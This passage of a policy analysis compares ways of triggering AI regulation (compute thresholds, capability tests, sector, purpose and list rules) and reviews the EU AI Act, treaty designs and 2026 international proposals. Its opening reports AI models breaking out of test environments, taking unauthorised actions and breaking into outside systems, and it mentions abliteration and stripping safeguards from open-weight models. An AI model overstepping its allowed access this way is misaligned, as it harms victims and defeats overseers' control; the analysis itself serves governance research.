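The testers had a peaceful purpose, so a ban on weapons work would not have applied. The harm did not depend on an export either. A national cybersecurity authority could have acted once a victim complained. The compute rule would have applied early if its security duties extended to test environments. Anthropic believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents.

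The capability rule would have identified these models as skilled hackers, but it relies on tests like those that went wrong. It also measures what a model can do, whereas the incidents depended on what the models tended to do. When Anthropic recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Mythos 5.1 was willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time, although the system card rates its hacking skills as at least equal to its predecessor's. A threshold based on skill alone would therefore rate the newer model as at least as dangerous.

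Anthropic's existing tests did not cover the problem, because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has since added such an exercise to its tests.

Even Anthropic, which held the records, was slow to notice the incidents. In July it disclosed three after reviewing 141,006 test runs. Staff found a fourth, from January, only in August, in records the first search had missed. A later search of about 481 million records found no similar or worse cases.

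California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives 72 hours (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Neither deadline helps until someone discovers the incident. A developer might also decide that a break-in was not serious enough to count. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU's AI Act that found no duty to report near misses.

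Members of the UK Parliament had similar doubts after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and asked the government in a letter which reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate.

Anthropic has given METR access to staff and records for an independent investigation, which is useful for learning from the incidents but began after Anthropic had found them. Another case came to light because a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, was running the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during the exercise, in which testers had deliberately provided internet access.

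### Last year's ability in a small open model

Suppose a small firm trains a model by distillation, matches last year's best model in biology and publishes the weights. The distilled model in the earlier calculation took 9.2 × 10²³ operations in total, less than a tenth of the compute threshold. A threshold tied to the largest current training run would exempt it by an even wider margin. A definition that covers only systems less than a year behind the leaders would also exempt the firm's model, since it would be about a year behind when it appeared.

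The model would still be as useful to an attacker as last year's leader was, and perhaps more useful, because its developer loses control of the weights once they are published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that people have already used further training to remove safeguards from open-weight models and recover hazardous information about pandemic agents. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, recommends particular care with open-weight models.

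A capability rule can thus apply early only if it applies before publication. It also needs a fixed baseline. But if developers only have to test models above the compute threshold, nobody will have tested this one. Governments could fund short tests of new open models, or require websites that distribute weights to arrange them. Short tests would be much cheaper than full evaluations, but a firm could still avoid the website requirement by publishing the weights elsewhere.

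The year's delay gives defenders time to repair software flaws that last year's model could exploit. It gives much less protection against a biological weapon, because immunizing a population is much harder than patching software.

### AI research inside the developer

A company can use a model for months without selling it, for example to write code, design experiments and help train a successor. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally for a period before release.

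Internal versions of a model can be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper write that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change code or launch training runs. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic treats catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as more likely in internal use than in outside use.

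The sector, purpose and list rules hardly apply. AI research belongs to no traditional sector, its purpose is lawful, and the model does not cross a border unless foreign staff use it. The compute rule could apply before anyone uses the model, but it would not count the run-time compute that thousands of copies use for research.

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of American and European rules as they stood in January 2026. A draft U.S. federal bill defined deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on improper deployment could not apply to a model used only internally. Laws in California and New York require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send officials confidential summaries every quarter. Some of these duties begin when a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

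The European position is less clear. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the market. The Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its explanatory recitals treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore think most internal models in regular use are covered, though nobody has tested that reading. The code of practice, however, requires detailed model reports only when a developer places a model on the market.

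A regulator may have the power to demand information but not know whom to ask. New York's law helps by requiring large developers to register, but registration does not reveal which internal models they have. A model may also change considerably between quarterly summaries without any single change looking important, if the company retrains it a little every day and adds new tools.

The capability rule correctly targets the automation of research here, but its tests may give a late warning. In September Anthropic still rated its newest model well below its human researchers, and METR's tests gave a similar result. In November the UK AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute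 stressed its uncertainty.

These findings are consistent, since a model can remain below full automation while quickly getting closer to it. They suggest that a duty that begins only at full automation would begin too late. The British government has offered developers independent evaluations by the institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but developers can decline them.

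### Hiring and companions

Ordinary uses can do harm even when a model works as its users expect. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applications, and it rejects 60 per cent of men and 70 per cent of equally qualified women. No single applicant can see the difference, so the employer, a labour inspector or a researcher has to compare many applications to find it.

A compute threshold does not help, because a small model can discriminate as much as a large one. A test for dangerous abilities does not help either, because ranking applications is the task the employer wanted done. The purpose rule fails for the same reason. The sector rule works well, because an employment regulator can require employers to check a system for bias before using it and can investigate complaints afterwards.

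Both rules could miss harm from companion chatbots. A company may sell one as entertainment, while a lonely teenager uses it as a friend and an adult uses it as a therapist. Health, consumer and child-protection agencies could each assume that another is responsible. Dependence may also build up over months, so a test before release may not detect it. Parents, doctors or researchers would be more likely to notice, but only after some users had been harmed.

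Public records of AI incidents help reveal such harms, but only if somebody recognises and reports them. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The rise could reflect more harm, more use or more reporting.

An international body may not need to take on this case. Dennis and colleagues found weaker benefits from international action on bias than on evaluations, and a national labour inspector can punish a local employer without access to the model's weights. There is more reason to cooperate on companion services that operate across borders, but the shared rules could still apply to the service instead of the underlying model.

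### A hundred invented models

Errors can accumulate when a compute threshold decides which models to test. In an example with invented numbers, five of 100 new models are dangerous. Eighteen models are above the threshold, three of them dangerous and 15 harmless. The 82 below it include the other two dangerous models.

A capability test finds every dangerous model but wrongly flags one harmless model in five. Applied to all 100 models, it gives 19 false alarms, three above the line and 16 below it. A weaker version of the test gives the same false alarms but misses two dangerous models, one on each side of the line.

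| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line alone | 0 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Good test of every model | 100 | 5 | 0 | 19 |
| Compute line, then good test | 18 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Weaker test of every model | 100 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| Compute line, then weaker test | 18 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Using the compute line first saves 82 tests and avoids 16 false alarms. With the good test, the price is two missed models. With the weaker test, the combined rule catches only

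3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5

of the dangerous models, because a model has to be above the line and then fail the test. Better testing can raise that share to three-fifths but no further, since the evaluators never see the two dangerous models below the line.

Suppose that small firms publish another five dangerous models, all below the compute line, by copying the abilities of the first five. The compute line followed by the weaker test still catches two models, but now out of ten. The inspectors' results would look the same as before, even though the share of dangerous models they caught had halved.

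The harm from a false alarm depends on the rule. A harmless model above the compute line needs a few weeks of testing, while a harmless model that fails the capability test may face restrictions that keep useful answers from scientists. Filters on individual requests raise a similar problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but continued to block work that could also help an attacker, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

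### Rules about models and rules about conduct

Across the six cases, rules attached to a model apply earliest, because developers can count training compute and test abilities before anyone outside the company uses the product. These rules do little when an ordinary ability causes harm because of how people use it. Sector and purpose rules concern people's conduct, so they can deal with a biased employer or an attacker, but they usually apply late or not at all when the risk is a dangerous capability. Schwab and colleagues found a similar effect in national laws, where prohibitions mostly concern conduct and "enforcement waits on harm". Lists can apply early to specialised tools, but they lose most of their effect once somebody publishes the listed item.

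In the cases of the dangerous general-purpose model, the security tests and internal research, the developer has the best evidence. A more accurate capability threshold will not help if only the developer can see that a model has crossed it. A compute threshold is unusual because a chip supplier can confirm part of the evidence without the developer's help. This is a reason to keep one even though it misses small and specialised models.

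### The same model in different settings

Critics of capability triggers argue that such triggers ignore the context of use. The Fable and Mythos versions of Anthropic's models are again an example. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for the less restricted Mythos. A rule based only on the underlying model would miss this difference, as well as the extra permissions that Kwon and Casper describe in internal versions.

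A well-designed capability rule can answer much of this objection by using the test to determine which models need controls and the setting to determine which controls. *ABC-Bench* suggests a more detailed version. It recommends reducing every model's ability to evade DNA order screening, but keeping some other laboratory skills available in tiers. Evaluators would also have to retest a model when its developer adds tools, since new tools can change what the whole system can do.

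The objection remains strong where the harm does not depend on a rare ability. A hiring system can discriminate without exceptional skill, and the break-ins depended on a faulty test environment and reckless behaviour as well as skill. These cases need rules about how organisations use and supervise models, because adding more abilities to the list would not bring them under control.

### Responsibility for the whole model

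The main argument against domain-based mandates is that they leave no institution responsible for the model as a whole, even when each one does its own job. This objection is strongest for general-purpose models. It is weaker for a specialised protein model, which fits naturally under a body of biology experts who may understand its risks better than a general AI agency would.

Supporters of sector rules can reply that the existing bodies should share their findings, and that many governments have no authority over the leading developers. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that states without a frontier developer can achieve more by governing how people use models. This gives such a state a practical reason to strengthen its sector regulators, and the hiring case supports it, but it does not help those regulators find out what happens inside a foreign developer.

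Sharing information also does not settle who decides. If a biological weapons body asks a developer to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model, vaccine researchers may lose a useful assistant. A health agency might object, and both bodies could be right within their own mandates. The developer cannot train the same model both with and without that knowledge. It could offer two versions to different users, but somebody would still have to decide who gets which. Anthropic made such a decision itself in August 2026, when it relaxed the biology blocks on Fable 5.

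## Combining the rules in one agreement, and what states have proposed

Each of the five kinds of rule misses cases that another would cover, so lawmakers and treaty drafters often combine several. They can put two tiers of rules in one law, agree on a general treaty and add protocols later, or leave separate institutions in place and connect them.

### Two tiers in one law: the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people use them for. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added a second tier for general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024.

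The original tier consists mainly of high-risk uses, listed by field. Havtil's *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway* explains the Act because Norway plans to adopt it. It gives health, education, justice, safety and working life as examples. An annex to the Act lists eight areas, and the Act separately covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. Anyone who sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data and make human oversight possible. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas, but adding another area requires new legislation.

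Under the second tier, anyone who provides a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and give information to firms that build on it. Providers of models above the compute threshold must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks.

A company can fall under both tiers. Suppose it trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and uses it in its own tool for ranking job applicants. As the model's provider, it has to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. As the tool's provider, it has to check whether the tool treats men and women alike. Neither test could replace the other, but the paperwork overlaps, and one serious failure could require two reports.

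If another firm builds the tool, that firm takes on the high-risk duties and depends on the model maker for information. An employer who adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants can also legally become a provider. But under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally counts as a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

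Two of the earlier cases remain problems. A companion chatbot doesn't clearly belong to any of the eight areas, so its seller may have to do little more than tell users they are talking to a machine. A small model distilled from a larger one stays below the compute threshold, so its developer has only the basic duties unless the Commission designates the model.

The two tiers have also moved at different speeds. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the duties until the standards were ready, or until a final date for each group of systems at the latest. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states wanted more certainty, and in May 2026 they agreed on fixed dates of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028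 for products.

The code of practice for general-purpose models was also about two months late, but the duties themselves began on time in August 2025. Models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. Lawmakers added this tier of duties last, but it took effect first, so rules meant to protect people from pathogens apply earlier than rules meant to protect job applicants.

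The May agreement also dealt with double supervision. National authorities normally supervise high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises models. Under the agreement, the AI Office would supervise the model and the system if one company makes both, with exceptions for fields such as policing and banking. The company in the example would answer to one regulator. A competitor that built the same tool on another company's model would still answer to a national authority.

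States copying this design in a treaty would have to agree on a list of uses and a definition of covered models at the same time, without an equivalent of the European Commission to fill in the details. They could at least copy the separate starting dates, which allowed one tier to be delayed without delaying the other.

### A general treaty with protocols

A framework convention sets out a shared aim and some general duties and leaves the demanding rules to protocols that states negotiate later and join separately. The ozone treaties followed this pattern. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited eight at first and now controls nearly a hundred.

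This arrangement lets a government accept that a problem exists before it accepts a limit, which is useful when the science is unsettled, but it also lets the government stop there. The United States joined the climate convention of 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for rich countries. To prevent membership without obligations, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires every state to accept at least two protocols. Its weakness is that its members decide by consensus. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and in September 2026 ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still asking them to start negotiating a treaty.

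The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves out national defence. It lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, so its duties are least certain for the firms that build frontier models. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, is broader and includes catastrophic misuse, loss of control and fair access to AI's benefits.

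If states wrote separate protocols for health, weapons and transport, the convention would reproduce the gap between domain-based mandates, because no body would examine a model used in all three fields. One protocol could instead cover the testing and security of frontier models while others covered uses. An AI agent that operates a biological design tool might then fall under two protocols. The parties would need to agree on which body leads, or the developer might have to run similar tests twice and satisfy two standards. A state with a leading developer could also join every protocol except the one on models.

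### Separate institutions with links between them

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a group of overlapping institutions, none of which is in charge of the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced it in 2004 to describe the rules on plant genetic resources, a subject that agricultural, trade, patent and conservation bodies all claimed. AI governance is already a regime complex. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes it as increasingly fragmented and expanding fast.

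Its advantage is that a group of willing governments can start work on evaluations without waiting for the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to settle their arguments about inspections. If one body fails, the others carry on. Governments can also connect their efforts easily. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers from the two countries agreed to explore cooperation in several areas, including sharing testing practices and closer dialogue to promote "more complementary and interoperable" international AI governance. The statement creates no legal obligations, and it covers defence cooperation as well as safety.

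A single incident can create several reporting duties. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a British power company. The developer might have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York. Under a bill described by the Prime Minister's Office, the power company would have 24 hours to report a serious attack to the British authorities. Each authority would apply its own definition of an incident, and unless they shared their reports, the British might know about the damage but not the agent, while the Americans might know about the agent but not the damage. If the agent had been caught before it did any damage, perhaps nobody would have to report it.

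### The September call and its signatories

The first of the 2026 proposals, the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came out on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Its signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are ...".

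In the English text, the last phrase means that states would meet when somebody crosses the capability thresholds. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, includes a news agency summary in which the institution would instead summon the states that cross the limits. The call does not describe the thresholds, assign anyone to test for them or oblige the states to do anything once they have met.

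Reports also differ on how many countries signed. The launch text lists 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of Finland, 2026) also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Komaitis's figure is more than 30. The call remained open for signature, so each number may have been correct when it was published.

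The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the call's signatories at launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that a missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition. France, for example, soon issued a similar declaration of its own. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told NRK that the call was a promise to want to make rules, with no treaty, obligation or possibility of sanctions.

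### From the Security Council to Bridgetown

Two days after the call, company heads and scientists briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three areas for cooperation. The first was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was a system for evaluation and verification that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their promises. The third was common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with notification of incidents that matter to global security.

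A state that uses AI to make a biological weapon already violates the Biological Weapons Convention, so the ban would add little if it only repeated Article I. It could add more by forbidding governments to supply anyone with a model for such work, which would close Article III's gap on terrorists. The other two areas have a much wider scope than the ban, since evaluators would have to examine general-purpose models to find out which could help make a biological weapon.

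The other speakers mostly focused on information. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for shared standards for measuring capabilities. Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, was the victim of the July break-in, suggested requiring developers to share complete records of what their agents do.

France's Paris Call followed on 9 November. According to the text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), it covers frontier models, particularly the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and loss of control. The signatories want a common framework for evaluation and a public collection of the results that are safe to publish. Developers promise ways to shut a model down "including during training and internal use". The September call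 demanded testing before deployment, which could miss this stage. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

Governments have published slightly different versions of the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. Such differences hardly matter in a political declaration, but in a treaty one word could determine whether inspectors had a mandate.

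OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, although the US government did not. Neither list includes Google, Meta or any Chinese company. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA considers the declaration weak. For instance, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the text does not define a frontier model.

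The last two plans are broader and less specific. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. That would go further than the American state laws. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

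A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check them, and AI serves the public and is kept from "bad actors". The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so Burnham would negotiate with the governments whose absence weakened the earlier texts.

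| Proposal | What it covers | Trigger | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Frontier models | Capability thresholds, undefined | A meeting of states |
| Amodei's plan | Biological weapons work that uses AI; frontier models | A forbidden purpose; test results; serious incidents | A ban, common tests and notification |
| Paris Call | Frontier models, especially cyber and CBRN misuse and loss of control | Being a frontier model, undefined; serious incidents | Disclosure, some outside evaluation, shutdown mechanisms and alerts |
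| Guterres's request | AI risks worldwide | Not specified | A framework with independent oversight |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | AI in general, with frontier models as the main worry | Not specified | Human control, disclosure and independent checks |

Neither the four published texts and speeches behind the first four rows nor the British announcement includes a procedure for changing the scope later. The Paris signatories have not set even an initial scope for incident reporting. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help "and what its scope could be".

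### What Washington and Beijing might accept

American officials have objected more to a general mandate than to international rules as such. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States voted against the members of the UN scientific panel, even though the panel only assesses evidence and has no military remit. At the General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump again rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, a page from the Future of Life Institute. Yet a year earlier Trump had proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

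China has asked for more institutions and a wider scope. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported UN discussions of an international institution to govern AI and called for testing based on levels of risk. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would, among other things, share technology with developing countries.

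A Chinese negotiator could therefore ask for access to chips in return for accepting safety tests, the kind of link between issues that Koremenos and colleagues describe. An American negotiator would resist, since the United States restricts those chips on security grounds. The dispute over Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that such an argument can last a long time.

The United States and China have made a very narrow agreement before. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections and gave up nothing that either was known to want. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons might attract the same support, because both countries already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. Notification of serious incidents also seems possible, although reporting a company's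 worst failure may reveal how far its research has progressed. Either government seems much less likely to let a foreign evaluator decide whether one of its country's unreleased models has crossed a capability threshold.

### A narrow agreement first, or a broad one

Two nuclear treaties are encouraging precedents for starting with a narrow agreement. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without on-site inspections. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents whose fallout could harm a neighbour. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined.

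Both agreements concerned events that other countries could detect. Swedish monitors noticed the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted to the accident. A narrow agreement on AI would be as easy to verify only if its subject were as visible. Biological weapons research is less visible, and the Biological Weapons Convention's narrow scope has not helped its members agree on inspections. A notification rule for AI incidents might work better, at least for break-ins, since the victim may report them.

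The test ban also shows the danger of starting small. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out most of its tests after signing. Public fear of fallout had pushed governments to act, and that fear faded as the fallout declined. States did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons could have a similar effect if governments treated it as their answer to AI. It would leave out the break-ins and the loss of human control that the signatories of the September call warned about, as well as the automation of research inside companies, which the call does not cover.

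Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to begin with broad controls. He asks every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and shut non-compliant companies out of its market. Each government can do this alone, without waiting for a treaty. But a small country that closes its market may lose useful services without changing what an American or Chinese developer trains.

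The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. The dangers it lists range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. A prohibition suits engineered pandemics because causing one takes a specific act that can be banned, but mass unemployment doesn't result from any such act and would need a different kind of rule.

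A first agreement may not use up the political will for later ones. The Montreal Protocol also began with a short list, but its parties met every year, and expert panels regularly told them what the list was missing. The 1963 treaty had no such routine. This was not the only difference, since industry found substitutes for the first banned chemicals fairly quickly, whereas armies had no substitute for nuclear tests. Still, a narrow first agreement on AI could at least require regular meetings and a scientific review.

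### Who would move the line

Consensus lets every member veto a rule it dislikes, which makes it attractive to powerful states. But any member can also block a correction, and Wassenaar's experience with hacking tools shows how long even an acknowledged mistake can last. The G20 also works by consensus, so a Manchester Compact that included thresholds might be hard to revise even if all the members signed it.

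Majority voting is faster but can require states to accept decisions they voted against. ICAO makes this tolerable by letting governments declare that they will depart from a standard. The Montreal Protocol instead lets its parties tighten limits on already listed chemicals if two-thirds vote in favor, including majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision binds all parties, normally after six months, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment, as it did for hydrofluorocarbons.

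An AI treaty could divide decisions in the same way. Its members might lower the threshold for biological assistance by a vote, but need an amendment to regulate a new danger such as mass persuasion. Ordinary updates would be quick, but members could not regulate an unforeseen danger until the amendment took effect, unless the treaty allowed temporary controls in the meantime.

A technical body could act faster than either, perhaps within months, as some companies do when they revise their own thresholds. Few governments would let such a body decide alone, but the international drug treaties show a possible compromise. Experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) assess a substance and recommend how strictly to control it, and the 53 states on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then vote. In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing cannabis from the strictest category under the 1961 drug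 convention, and the Commission agreed in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25.

For AI, the experts could decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, while states voted on where the threshold should be. The experts' decision would be mostly a matter of evidence, though evaluators from a country with a leading developer would have an interest in the answer. Setting the threshold requires judging how much risk to accept, and governments are unlikely to leave that to testers.

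Under any of these procedures, members will sometimes fail to agree on a new threshold, and the old one will stay in place. A compute threshold would then miss more and more dangerous models as developers learned to train them with less compute, but a capability threshold would still cover every model that reached the dangerous ability, as long as evaluators could keep their tests up to date without a vote.
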